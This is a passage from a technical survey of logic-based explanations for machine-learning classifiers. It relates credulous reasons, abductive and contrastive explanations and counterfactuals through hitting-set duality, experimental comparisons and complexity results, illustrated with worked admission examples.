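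A method by Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018), also among the nine, produces pertinent negatives, which belong to the family, and pertinent positives, which do not. A pertinent negative is something absent from the input that would change the class if added, such as a stroke that would turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. It is a credulous reason because it consists of new values that change the class. A pertinent positive is a small part of the input that is enough for the current class, such as the strokes that make the image look like a 3. It consists of old values, so it violates Novelty, and writing it over the image changes nothing. Like an abductive explanation, it answers the why question, but its guarantee is weaker because the method tests it against a blank background and not against every possible completion.

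So "nearly all" is a fair description of the counterfactuals these methods aim for, but not of everything they return.

### When nothing is near enough, or nothing is nearest

Every instance has a credulous reason, but an explainer that selects by distance can still return nothing. In the outing example, the nearest reason for x₃ is at distance 4, so the threshold explainer returns nothing if its threshold is 4 or less.

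No threshold τ guarantees an explanation for every classifier and still narrows down the reasons. If some instance y is at distance τ or more from x, a classifier could put y in one class and all other instances in another. Then y would be the only witness for x, and it would be too far away. To satisfy Success, τ must therefore be greater than the largest distance between two instances, in which case the explainer returns every credulous reason. Amgoud and Cooper give rankings for the other three explainers but not for this one. A faithful ranking always has something at the top, so it cannot represent an explainer that sometimes returns nothing.

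With continuous features, the distance explainer can also have no answer. If a bank approves every income above $35,000, no approved income is nearest to a rejected applicant's. Lewis discussed the same difficulty with a line slightly under an inch long. If we imagine the line longer than an inch, there is no shortest length it could have. The explainers based on inclusion or on the number of changes do have an answer for the applicant, but it contains infinitely many incomes.

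A nearest counterfactual may exist when x is accepted but not when x is rejected. Cooper and Marques-Silva study classifiers that accept x if its score f(x) is greater than t and reject it otherwise, where each real-valued feature has a lower and an upper bound. Assume that all features are real-valued, that f is continuous and that d is the sum of the absolute differences. If x is rejected and y is accepted, we can move y slightly towards x and keep its score above t. The new point is nearer to x, so no accepted instance is nearest. This argument fails for an accepted x because the rejected instances include those with a score of exactly t, and if any rejected instances exist, one of them is nearest. A bank with such a classifier could tell an approved customer the smallest change that would have led to a rejection, but it could not tell a rejected customer the smallest change that would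 have led to approval.

The bank with the income rule would have a nearest counterfactual of $35,000 if it also approved that exact income, or $35,000.01 if it counted income in whole cents. Ignatiev and colleagues require real-valued features to be divided into intervals beforehand, which would give the reason {(income, above $35,000)}. This matches the bank's condition exactly, but only because one of the intervals begins at $35,000. An interval from $30,000 to $40,000 would contain both approved and rejected incomes, and the classifier could not assign it a single class without changing the bank's rule.

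## How abductive explanations relate to the credulous family

### No set is of both kinds

No set of literals is both an abductive explanation of x and a credulous reason. An abductive explanation contains only literals of x, and a credulous reason contains none of them, so a set that was both would be empty. The empty set is not an abductive explanation, because it doesn't guarantee a class, and it is not a credulous reason, because writing it over x leaves the class unchanged. The argument doesn't use minimality, so it also applies to weak abductive explanations.

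An explainer that returns abductive explanations therefore violates both Novelty and Weak Validity. Even so, anyone who has all the credulous reasons against a decision can work out every abductive explanation for it.

### Abductive explanations as hitting sets

Fixing a set S of features at their values in x guarantees the class of x if and only if every credulous reason changes at least one feature in S.

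To see why, suppose fixing S does not guarantee the class. Then some instance y agrees with x on S but has a different class, so the credulous reason y \ x changes no feature in S. Conversely, if some credulous reason R changes no feature in S, then x↓R agrees with x on S but has a different class, so fixing S does not guarantee the class.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The sets of features that guarantee the class are therefore the hitting sets of the credulous reasons' changed features, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

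We need to hit only the minimal sets of changed features, since every other set contains a minimal one. These are the contrastive explanations, so the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

The converse also holds. A set T of features is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when fixing the features outside T fails to guarantee the class. That happens exactly when no abductive explanation lies wholly outside T, which means that T hits every abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. Ignatiev and colleagues proved both directions in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*.

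Here are two applicants to the college, with each explanation written as a set of features:

| Applicant (E, F, W, G) | Decision | Credulous reasons | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | admit | 9 | {E}, {W, G} | {E, W}, {E, G} |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | deny | 7 | {E, F}, {E, W}, {E, G} | {E}, {F, W, G} |

For the admitted applicant, a hitting set must contain E, because {E} has no other member, and it must also contain W or G. For the rejected applicant, E alone hits all three pairs, and a hitting set without E must contain F, W and G. The same reasoning works from right to left. For example, a set that hits both {E, W} and {E, G} must contain E or both W and G.

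Ignatiev and colleagues' own proof uses contradictory statements. The literals of x, together with the classifier, contradict the claim that the class is not κ(x). An abductive explanation is a smallest set of x's literals that still contradicts this claim, and a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of literals whose removal ends the contradiction. Raymond Reiter, who also introduced default logic, studied the same relation for faulty devices in the 1980s. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given what the device does, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of broken components that includes at least one from every conflict.

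The duality is also a good check on explanations worked out by hand. Ignatiev and colleagues' running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for any long item and "reads" for any short item that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "reads" if the user knows the author and "skips" otherwise. For a short item by a known author that starts a new thread, they give length and thread as the only abductive explanation.

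If that were right, the thread alone would be a contrastive explanation. But the tree also predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author, so changing only the thread does not change the prediction. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, so there is a second abductive explanation, {length, author}. This error affects the example but not the theorem.

### What follows from the duality

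It follows that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) lists among its duality results. Removing a feature from a minimal hitting set leaves some set in the collection without a hit, and that set must contain the feature. For example, F is irrelevant to the admission of (1, 1, 1, 1), so no contrastive explanation contains it either.

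Darwiche and Ji express the duality as a formula. Their example uses a larger admission rule with a fifth feature, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. Luna does, and she also passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, and has applied before. The complete reason for her admission is

(exam or grades) and (exam or work) and hometown and (applied before or grades or work).

Each of the four parts is a contrastive explanation. For instance, Luna would not have got in if she had failed the exam and had poor grades. Choosing one item from each part and removing any redundant items gives the four abductive explanations, all of which include her hometown. Three add the exam and either grades, work experience or an earlier application, while the fourth adds grades and work experience.

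The duality also explains why we can find a shortest abductive explanation by collecting counterexamples to successive candidates. Each counterexample is the witness of a credulous reason, so each new candidate is a smallest hitting set of the credulous reasons found so far. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the search could run like this:

| Features fixed | Rejected applicant with those values | Features that differ |
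|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 1, 0, 0) | E, W, G |
| G | (0, 1, 1, 1) | E |
| E | (1, 1, 0, 0) | W, G |
| E, W | none | – |

The search needed three of the nine credulous reasons. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding contrastive examples and then their smallest hitting set is often more efficient than computing a smallest explanation directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can do it in practice.

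Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, prove a duality between counterfactuals and rule-based explanations, and repeatedly call an existing counterfactual explainer while building the rules. In their experiments, the rules were better than those of two earlier systems, Anchor and MinSetCover, and took no longer to compute.

Such a method can give a wrong result if the explainer misses some credulous reasons. If the explainer found only {(E, 0)} for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the exam alone would look like an abductive explanation, although the college rejects some applicants who passed it. A final check that no counterexample remains prevents this mistake.

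*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the duality still holds if we consider only instances within a given distance of x. The argument is the same but uses only credulous reasons whose witnesses are within that distance. If we allow one change to (1, 1, 1, 1), the only credulous reason is {(E, 0)}, so the exam result alone guarantees admission within that distance. If we allow two changes, {(W, 0), (G, 0)} is also a credulous reason, and the two original abductive explanations return. For the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), no single change leads to admission, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation at distance one. This version lets programmers use robustness-testing tools, which check whether any instance near x has a different class and have become much faster in recent years.

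Conversely, the abductive explanations do not determine the credulous reasons. Suppose there are two binary features and x is (0, 0). One classifier outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and another does so if exactly one feature is 1. For both classifiers, the only abductive explanation of x is the whole of x. But changing both features changes the class only under the "at least one" rule.

When features have more than two values, abductive explanations also don't show which new values would change the class. For example, the only abductive explanation for x₃, the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, is the whole instance. This implies that changing the temperature alone could change the class, but it doesn't show that hot would do so and mild would not.

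### Credulous reasons as parts of global reasons

A global sufficient reason against κ(x) includes any of x's own literals that it relies on, while a credulous reason omits them. Amgoud and Cooper prove that removing these literals from a global reason always leaves a credulous one, and that every credulous reason can be obtained this way.

For the proof, let H be a global reason and let R be H \ x. Writing R over x gives an instance that contains H, because the literals we removed from H are still in x. Its class is therefore not κ(x). Since R contains only new values, it is a credulous reason. Conversely, let R be a credulous reason with witness y. The complete instance y is a global reason, because the only instance that contains it is y itself, and y \ x is R.

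In the outing example, removing the literals of x₃ from the six global reasons against the cinema leaves the five credulous reasons for x₃. The count drops by one because {hot} and the complete instance {hot, reading} both become {hot}.

One global reason can lead to different credulous reasons for different people. The set {(F, 1), (W, 0), (G, 0)} rules out admission for anybody. Three admitted applicants already have different parts of it:

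| Applicant (E, F, W, G) | Part the applicant already has | Credulous reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (F, 1) | {(W, 0), (G, 0)} |
| Susan (1, 1, 0, 1) | (F, 1), (W, 0) | {(G, 0)} |
| Greg (1, 0, 1, 0) | (G, 0) | {(F, 1), (W, 0)} |

When there are only two classes, ruling out one class guarantees the other. The global reasons against admission are therefore the sufficient reasons for rejection, in the older sense and possibly with superfluous literals. So the answer to "why was this applicant not rejected?" comes from the reasons other applicants are rejected. With three classes this no longer works. For example, {mild} rules out the beach but guarantees neither the mountain nor the cinema.

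Every minimal credulous reason (one with no credulous reason as a proper subset) can be found from the minimal global reasons. Suppose R is a minimal credulous reason and y is its witness. Removing literals from y for as long as the rest still rules out κ(x) gives a minimal global reason H contained in y. Then H \ x is a credulous reason contained in R, and since R is minimal, H \ x = R.

A developer could therefore compute the minimal global reasons against a class once and reuse them for every instance of that class. The results must then be filtered, because removing the features an instance already has from a minimal global reason can leave a credulous reason that is not minimal. The three minimal global reasons against Jackie's rejection each combine a pass in the exam with one other feature: an earlier application, work experience or good grades. Removing what she already has leaves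 {(E, 1)} twice and {(E, 1), (G, 1)} once, and the good grades in the last set are superfluous because {(E, 1)} is already sufficient.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already used both steps in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). They call a minimal global reason against a class a "counterexample", and prove that it conflicts on some feature with every reason for that class. The counterexamples are the minimal consistent sets that do this. For example, (E, 0) alone conflicts with all three minimal reasons for admission, and so do (F, 1), (W, 0) and (G, 0) together. These two sets are the minimal reasons for rejection.

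An adversarial example is defined here as the instance nearest to x with a different class. Taking the counterexample nearest to x and filling in the features it leaves out with x's values produces this instance. The literals that change form a credulous reason.

### Abductive explanations of the witness

Abductive explanations of the witness can show which old values a credulous reason relies on. If R is a minimal credulous reason, every abductive explanation of its witness y contains all of R.

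Suppose that an abductive explanation A of y lacked some literal of R. Overwriting x with the literals of A gives an instance that contains A, so it has the class of y, which is not κ(x). Since y differs from x only in the literals of R, this instance differs from x only in the literals that R and A share. Those shared literals would form a smaller credulous reason, which contradicts the minimality of R.

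For (1, 1, 1, 1) and the reason {(W, 0), (G, 0)}, the witness is (1, 1, 0, 0). Its only abductive explanation is {(F, 1), (W, 0), (G, 0)}, which contains both changes. An abductive explanation may not contain every change if the reason is not minimal. For example, the reason {(E, 0), (F, 0)} has the witness (0, 0, 1, 1), whose abductive explanation {(E, 0)} leaves out the unnecessary change to F.

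In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues state only that some abductive explanation of the witness contains all the changes, but their argument works for every one. They use the result to compute what they call conjunctive counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation has three parts:

- the features that change
- a witness, which supplies their new values
- a support, which is a set of features that must keep their old values.

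A conjunctive counterfactual explanation combines new values for some features with supporting old values, kept from x, for others. Every instance with these values must have a class other than κ(x), whatever values the remaining features take. In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, the new values form a credulous reason if they all differ from x's, and adding the supporting old values gives a global one. A minimal conjunctive counterfactual explanation changes exactly the features of a contrastive explanation and adds the support.

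Their algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation by the deletion method and remembers the last witness it found. It then fixes all the values of this witness and tries to free the unchanged features one at a time. It never tests the changed features at this stage, because every abductive explanation of the witness contains them. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), testing the features in the order E, F, W, G gives:

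| Stage | Feature tested | What the solver looks for | Found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | E | rejected applicant with E = 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | E keeps its value |
| Changes | F | rejected applicant with E = 1, F = 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | F keeps its value |
| Changes | W | rejected applicant with E = 1, F = 1, W = 1 | none | W changes |
| Changes | G | rejected applicant with E = 1, F = 1, G = 1 | none | G changes |
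| Support | E | admitted applicant with F = 1, W = 0, G = 0 | none | E is free |
| Support | F | admitted applicant with W = 0, G = 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | F = 1 is the support |

The explanation is that, with neither work experience nor good grades, this applicant would have been rejected whatever the exam result, as long as this was a first application. The credulous reason {(W, 0), (G, 0)} omits both the requirement that this be a first application and the fact that the exam result doesn't matter.

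Testing W before the other features would have produced {(E, 0)} with an empty support instead. A credulous reason needs no support against the old class exactly when it is also sceptical.

The support need not be unique. Greg is the witness for Jackie's reason {(E, 1)}, and Greg's admission has two abductive explanations, so the support for Jackie can be either her earlier application or her work experience.

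With more than two classes, the algorithm can return a larger support than necessary to rule out the old class, because it guarantees the witness's specific class. For x₁, a hot day with a climber, {mild} rules out the beach without any support. If the algorithm uses x₂ as the witness, it guarantees the mountain, so the support must include the friend's liking for climbing.

### Counterfactuals about the closest worlds

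Conjunctive counterfactual explanations are partly a response to an older theory about sentences such as "if Jackie had passed the exam, the college would have admitted her". The philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analysed such sentences by comparing possible worlds. Roughly, the sentence is true if the college admits Jackie in all the worlds where she passed that are closest to the actual world.

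Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini apply this idea to classifiers in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*. The possible worlds are instances, and the distance between them is the Hamming distance.

Let R be a non-empty set of new values. Every instance that contains R differs from x on all the features in R, and only x↓R differs on nothing else, so x↓R is the single closest instance to x that contains R. Under this analysis, the sentence "if R had been the case, the class would have been different" is therefore true exactly when x↓R has a different class from x, that is, when R is a credulous reason.

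Amgoud and Cooper model Lewis's idea with a threshold on the size of the change, but Lewis's analysis doesn't need one. "Closest" means closest among the worlds where the "if" part is true, however far away those are. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the sentence about changing all four features and the one about failing the exam are both true. A preference for small changes is an additional requirement for choosing which true sentence to report.

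The "if" part can also be a disjunction, which allows for several equally close instances. Ignatiev and colleagues define a closest-world counterfactual explanation as the disjunction of all the nearest instances with a different class. If we omit the values that stay the same, the explanation for x₃ is "hot or skiing". The rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) would be told that a pass together with an earlier application, work experience or good grades would have led to admission.

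To compute an explanation that includes every nearest alternative, a program must find them all. There may be exponentially many, or infinitely many if features can take any real value. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation requires only one witness and no measure of distance, and it works with infinite domains.

### How the methods compare in practice

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both kinds of counterfactual explanation on the same 3,755 predictions they had used to time abductive and contrastive explanations. The predictions came from 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features each. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of decision trees with XGBoost and a small neural network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They allowed up to five minutes to compute each explanation.

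The algorithm for conjunctive explanations finished every time. It took 2.1 seconds on average for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks, with medians of 0.5 and 0.08 seconds. Enumerating the closest worlds, which was tried only on the tree ensembles, hit the time limit in 428 cases, about one in nine. The average was 51.9 seconds even when each unfinished run counted as only five minutes. The median was 2.2 seconds, so the method is often fast but sometimes very slow. In the completed runs, the number of closest worlds ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

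Conjunctive explanations had a median of one changed feature for both tree ensembles and networks, and the averages were close to two. The supports, which are the features that must stay the same, were much larger, with a median of 7 features for the tree ensembles and 17 for the networks. Changes and support together had a median size of 8 for the tree ensembles and 19 for the networks, compared with 8 and 15 for ordinary abductive explanations.

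They also compared their method with three that return a single counterfactual instance: DiCE, Growing Spheres, and the method of Wachter and colleagues. In this comparison, DiCE chose from random samples and then undid unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres samples instances at increasing distances from x until it finds one with a different class. A returned instance counted only if it had a different class when they ran it through the model again.

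| Model | Method | Verified instances | Features changed (average) | Share of cases where the conjunctive explanation changed no more features | Time in seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 95% | 5.5 |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 100% | 41.1 |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 97% | 27.6 |
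| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 99.7% | 4.2 |

Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading these results as a general ranking. Wachter and colleagues' method is designed to keep the total size of the changes small, not their number, so counting changed features doesn't measure how well it works. DiCE was also faster than the conjunctive method on the tree ensembles.

DiCE did better on some datasets, which the averages don't show. On the promoters dataset, its counterfactuals for the neural network changed 4.2 features on average, while the conjunctive explanations changed 6.1. This is possible because the conjunctive method guarantees that no changed feature is superfluous, but not that it makes as few changes as possible. In the worked example above, it changed both work experience and grades, although failing the exam alone would have been enough.

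An abductive explanation computed for a single counterfactual instance guarantees the new class for a whole set of instances. But the explanation may omit some of the suggested changes. This happened for 22.6% of DiCE's instances on the tree ensembles and 9.2% on the networks. For Growing Spheres the figures were 0.7% and 6.1%, and for Wachter and colleagues' method 99.2% and 82.6%. By the result about witnesses, each omission proves that the counterfactual contained a superfluous change.

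The value of the extra guarantee depends on how many features are free. For the tree ensembles, 58.3% of features were free on average, and only 0.2% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness. Some of these features were free only because the model ignored them. On the promoters dataset, the tree ensemble used only one of 58 features, so almost all were free, though not the one it used. Among the features that each ensemble used, an average of 48.9% were free.

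For the networks, only 17.4% of features were free, and 21.8% of the explanations covered the witness alone. About a third of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, where freeing even one more feature could restore the old class. An optional step in the algorithm moves the witness further from the boundary without changing any more features. This step took 4 milliseconds on average, raised the share of free features to 22.2% and reduced the share of explanations that covered only the witness to 11.8%.

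## How hard it is to check and to find a credulous reason

Measured running times depend on the models and solvers tested, while complexity theory describes how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the classifier. A yes/no question is in NP if a program given the right evidence can verify any "yes" in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), and in co-NP if the same holds for any "no". A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds an assignment that makes it true or proves that none exists. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every question in NP, so no solver can handle all formulas in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

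### Easy to check, hard to find

Amgoud and Cooper study classifiers that are Boolean formulas over n binary features, with class 1 where the formula is true and class 0 where it is false. To check whether E is a credulous reason against κ(x), a program checks that E shares no literal with x, changes x to match E, and evaluates the formula once on the result. They call this linear in the number of features, but evaluating a formula takes time proportional to its length, which can be much greater than n.

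To find a credulous reason, a program has to find a witness among up to 2<sup>n</sup> instances. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is NP-hard by hiding an arbitrary SAT problem in a classifier. Take any formula Φ over n features, add one more feature g, and let

κ = Φ and g.

Let x be the instance where every feature is 0. Its class is 0 because g is 0. Every witness has class 1, so it makes Φ true. A fast method for finding credulous reasons would therefore give a fast method for SAT.

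This argument has a small gap. If nothing makes Φ true, κ is constant, and the paper's definition of a classifier excludes constant functions. Every classifier has a credulous reason, so a method could assume that one exists. Such a method would still solve SAT. We could run it on "Φ and g", stop it at its time limit and check its answer. If the answer is a credulous reason, Φ can be true. Otherwise κ is not a classifier, so Φ is never true.

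One call to a SAT solver is enough to find a credulous reason. The solver looks for an instance that makes the formula true if x has class 0, or false if x has class 1. The reason consists of that instance's values for the features on which it differs from x. For Jackie, (0, 0, 1, 0), the solver might return the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1). The reason is then {(E, 1), (F, 1), (G, 1)}, although passing the exam alone would have been enough.

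### Sceptical reasons

Checking is the hard part for sceptical reasons. Every completion of E must have a class other than κ(x), and a set that leaves fifty binary features free has 2<sup>50</sup> completions. A single completion with the class of x shows that E is not a sceptical reason, so checking is in co-NP. It is also as hard as any problem in co-NP (co-NP-complete). Amgoud and Cooper prove this by reusing the classifier "Φ and g" with the all-zero instance. The set {(g, 1)} is a sceptical reason exactly when Φ is true under every assignment, and deciding that is co-NP-complete.

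With binary features, however, finding a sceptical reason takes only one evaluation of the classifier. A sceptical reason exists exactly when some instance that shares no value with x has a different class. With binary features, the only instance that shares no value with x is x with every value flipped, and if it has a different class, it is a sceptical reason. Flipping all four of Jackie's values gives Susan's application, which the college accepts, so Susan's application is a sceptical reason against Jackie's rejection.

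People rarely want a reason that changes everything. To shorten it, one drops literals as long as the rest still rule out the old class, and each attempt needs a solver call. With two classes, this is the same task as finding an abductive explanation of the flipped instance. For Jackie, the result is {(E, 1), (G, 1)}, which is also the abductive explanation of Susan's admission.

The shortcut also fails when features have three values. Let x be (2, …, 2) with class 0, and let the classifier agree with Φ on instances that contain only 0s and 1s. A sceptical reason then exists exactly when Φ is satisfiable, so finding one is NP-hard.

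For binary features, the five types compare as follows:

| Type | Checking one | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous sufficient | one evaluation | NP-hard, one solver call |
| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | one evaluation |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard, one solver call |
| Sceptical necessary | one evaluation | NP-hard, one solver call |
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard, at most n solver calls |

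When a solver call finds a witness for a credulous reason, the witness is also a global sufficient reason, and the original values it lacks form a sceptical necessary reason. To find a global necessary reason, the solver takes each literal of x in turn and searches for an instance of the same class without that literal.

### Checking that a reason is minimal

In their preprint, Amgoud and Cooper also claim linear time for checking the answers of the inclusion-based explainer, which returns a reason only if no other reason changes a proper subset of its features. In the proof, they test whether an answer changes the class but not whether it is minimal. For Jackie, {(E, 1), (G, 1)} passes this test, but the explainer would not return it because {(E, 1)} alone changes the class.

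The correct answer is that checking such a reason is co-NP-complete, and Amgoud and Cooper already have the construction that proves it. They use it for the explainer that returns the reasons with the fewest changes. The classifier is

κ = (Φ and g) or (f₁ and … and f<sub>n</sub> and g),

where f₁, …, f<sub>n</sub> are the features in Φ. Again x is all zeros and has class 0. The candidate E changes every feature to 1, and it is a credulous reason because the second bracket is then true.

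Each feature has only one new value, and E contains all of these values, so any other credulous reason is a proper subset of E. If another one exists, E is not inclusion-minimal and does not have the fewest changes. The two questions therefore have the same answer for this classifier, and the proof that one is hard also proves that the other is hard.

The construction needs one repair. Amgoud and Cooper say that a rival exists exactly when something makes Φ true. But if only the all-ones assignment does, the corresponding reason is E itself. With two features in Φ, the cases are:

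| Φ | Values of (f₁, f₂) that make it true | Rivals of E | Is E minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and not f₁ | none | none | yes |
| f₁ and not f₂ | (1, 0) | {(f₁, 1), (g, 1)} | no |
| f₁ and f₂ | (1, 1) | none | yes |

In the last row, E is minimal even though Φ can be true. To avoid this, we can first evaluate Φ with every feature set to 1. If Φ is true there, the SAT problem is solved. Otherwise, every assignment that makes Φ true gives a rival, and E is minimal exactly when there is no such assignment. We can also rule out the all-ones assignment by adding to Φ the condition that some new feature is 0.

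A rival is an instance of a different class that agrees with x on every feature outside E and on at least one feature in E. Checking that E is minimal is in co-NP, because a rival shows that E is not minimal and a program can verify a rival with one evaluation. In practice, a program evaluates the classifier once to confirm that E changes the class, then calls a solver once to look for a rival.

### Finding a minimal reason

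Amgoud and Cooper take the same shortcut in their proof about finding an inclusion-minimal reason. They take any witness y and return y \ x, which for Jackie could include the two superfluous changes above. However, their theorem allows up to n solver calls, and that bound is correct for binary features, because the deletion algorithm of Cooper and Marques-Silva makes one call per feature and flipping the features that remain gives the reason. When features have more than two values, the new values have to come from a witness, and the algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues keeps one.

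Amgoud and Cooper give no such bound for the explainer that minimises the number of changes. However, a solver can also require that at most k features change, so we can find the smallest possible k by binary search. With sixty binary features, this takes six calls. The result is also inclusion-minimal, but the counting condition can make each call slower.

### Comparison with abductive explanations

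Weak abductive explanations are the opposite case from credulous reasons. Finding one is trivial, because the whole instance always guarantees its own class, but checking whether a smaller set of its feature values also guarantees that class is co-NP-complete.

Minimal abductive and contrastive explanations are equally hard to find. At each step, the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations checks whether fixing certain features guarantees the class, and the one for contrastive explanations checks whether it fails to, so a program that can do one check can do the other. Cooper and Marques-Silva conclude that abductive explanations can be found in polynomial time for a family of classifiers exactly when contrastive ones can, assuming that fixing some features of a classifier in the family gives another classifier in the family.

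The difference in difficulty returns when we want the smallest explanation. The question whether a credulous reason with at most k changes exists is in NP, because a proposed reason is easy to check. Checking that a set of k literals guarantees the class is hard, and the question whether such a set exists belongs to a larger complexity class, Σ₂<sup>p</sup>, where a program may need a SAT solver even to verify a "yes".

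*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that, in specific models, a smallest contrastive explanation is easier to find than a smallest abductive one. For decision trees, finding the contrastive explanation takes polynomial time, but finding the abductive one is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding the contrastive explanation is NP-hard and finding the abductive one is Σ₂<sup>p</sup>-hard.

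Allowing exceptions makes abductive explanations harder to compute. If a set only has to make the class probable, finding a minimal one is NP-hard even for decision trees, because adding literals can lower the probability. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding to the set cannot lower the probability when it is averaged over all inputs. For trees with independent features, deletion then finds a minimal set in polynomial time. Such a set shows which features matter to the model in general, so it cannot replace an explanation of one applicant's rejection.

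### Which classifiers are tractable

In a decision tree, every leaf with a different class gives a credulous reason, which consists of the changes x needs to reach that leaf. The number of these reasons is therefore at most the number of leaves. Discarding every reason that contains another leaves exactly the contrastive explanations, and Audemard and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for binary features. The tree with twenty pairs of main and backup questions has twenty contrastive explanations for the all-yes instance, one per pair, compared with over a million abductive ones.

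Other classifiers compare a score with a threshold. When some features are fixed, the classifier is certain to accept if the lowest possible score is above the threshold, and certain to reject if the highest possible score is not. Explaining an acceptance therefore requires minimising the score, and explaining a rejection requires maximising it.

Checking and finding a credulous reason are both easy for linear scores, because we can choose the best value of each feature separately. They are also easy for monotone scores, where raising a feature never lowers the score, because the extremes occur when all free features have their lowest or highest values. The admission rule is monotone if we reverse F. The strongest possible applicant is (1, 0, 1, 1), so we can find the credulous reason {(E, 1), (G, 1)} for Jackie without a search. Deletion then shortens it to {(E, 1)}.

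For some families of classifiers, only one of the two decisions is easy to explain. Cooper and Marques-Silva describe a bank that scores couples on the higher salary plus a fraction of the lower one. It adds points if the older partner has reached a minimum age, and also if the younger is not above a maximum age. This score is submodular, meaning roughly that raising one feature helps less when the others are already high. Algorithms can minimise submodular scores over finite ordered domains in polynomial time, but maximising them is NP-hard in general. Acceptances by submodular classifiers are therefore easy to explain, but rejections can be hard.

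The opposite holds for classifiers that accept anyone who meets at least one of a list of conditions, each a conjunction of literals. To find a reason against a rejection, we can pick any condition that doesn't contradict itself and copy its literals. A reason against an acceptance has to make every condition false, and finding one is NP-hard. Such classifiers suit a bank that mainly has to explain its refusals.

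Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collect complexity results for many models. For four of the main ones, with binary features, the picture is:

| Model | One minimal explanation of either kind | Reason with the fewest changes | Smallest abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
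| Linear | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Monotone | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network (ReLU) | NP-hard | NP-hard | Σ₂<sup>p</sup>-hard |

Artelt and colleagues list monotone classifiers among those for which minimal-cost counterfactuals and smallest abductive explanations can be found in polynomial time. This is right for inclusion-minimal explanations but not for the smallest ones. Suppose that each feature says whether there is a camera at a certain road junction, and that the classifier accepts a plan if every road has a camera at one or both ends. Adding a camera never makes an accepted plan unacceptable, so the classifier is monotone. Making it accept a plan with no cameras, with as few changes as possible, means adding the fewest cameras that cover all the roads. Finding this number is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The smallest abductive explanation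 of the plan with a camera at every junction is the same set of cameras.

Even a nearly optimal counterfactual can be hard to find in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study Wachter and colleagues' objective, which combines the distance from x with a penalty for missing the target. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the best value, unless P = NP. They prove this for binary inputs and describe continuous features as largely unexplored.

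Solvers can be fast on many real models even when the problem is NP-hard. Izza and colleagues report that computing one abductive explanation is efficient in practice for decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles, but not for neural networks.

Conversely, finding two sufficiently different explanations can be hard even for a linear classifier. Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that it is NP-hard to find two contrastive explanations that differ in at least a given number of features, even when all features are binary, and that the same is true of abductive explanations. Their proof encodes the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. They note that this is one of the easiest NP-hard problems to solve in practice, so a program that offers several different reasons may still be fast enough.

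## When some inputs are impossible or unseen

Jackie failed the exam, and the smallest credulous reason against her rejection is {(E, 1)}. Its witness is Greg's application, which combines a pass in the exam with poor grades. Suppose that only applicants with good grades can pass. Then no real applicant could pass with poor grades as Greg did, so Jackie could not have passed without also having good grades. The definitions so far do not reflect this constraint because they count every combination of feature values.

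Amgoud and Cooper leave impossible and unseen inputs to be handled when selecting among credulous reasons. One of the extra selection properties they list is plausibility, which requires the new values to resemble those of instances seen in training. Some tools let the user state restrictions directly. In *ReasonX* (2026), for example, a user can require the age in a contrastive instance to be between 0 and 120. The restriction can also be built into the definitions.

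### Explanations relative to a set of allowed instances

Let D be the set of allowed instances, and let x be one of them. D can contain every instance that satisfies some constraints, or just the rows of a dataset. A set S of x's literals is sufficient relative to D if every instance in D that contains S has the same class as x. A credulous reason relative to D is a difference y \ x, where y is in D and has a different class from x.

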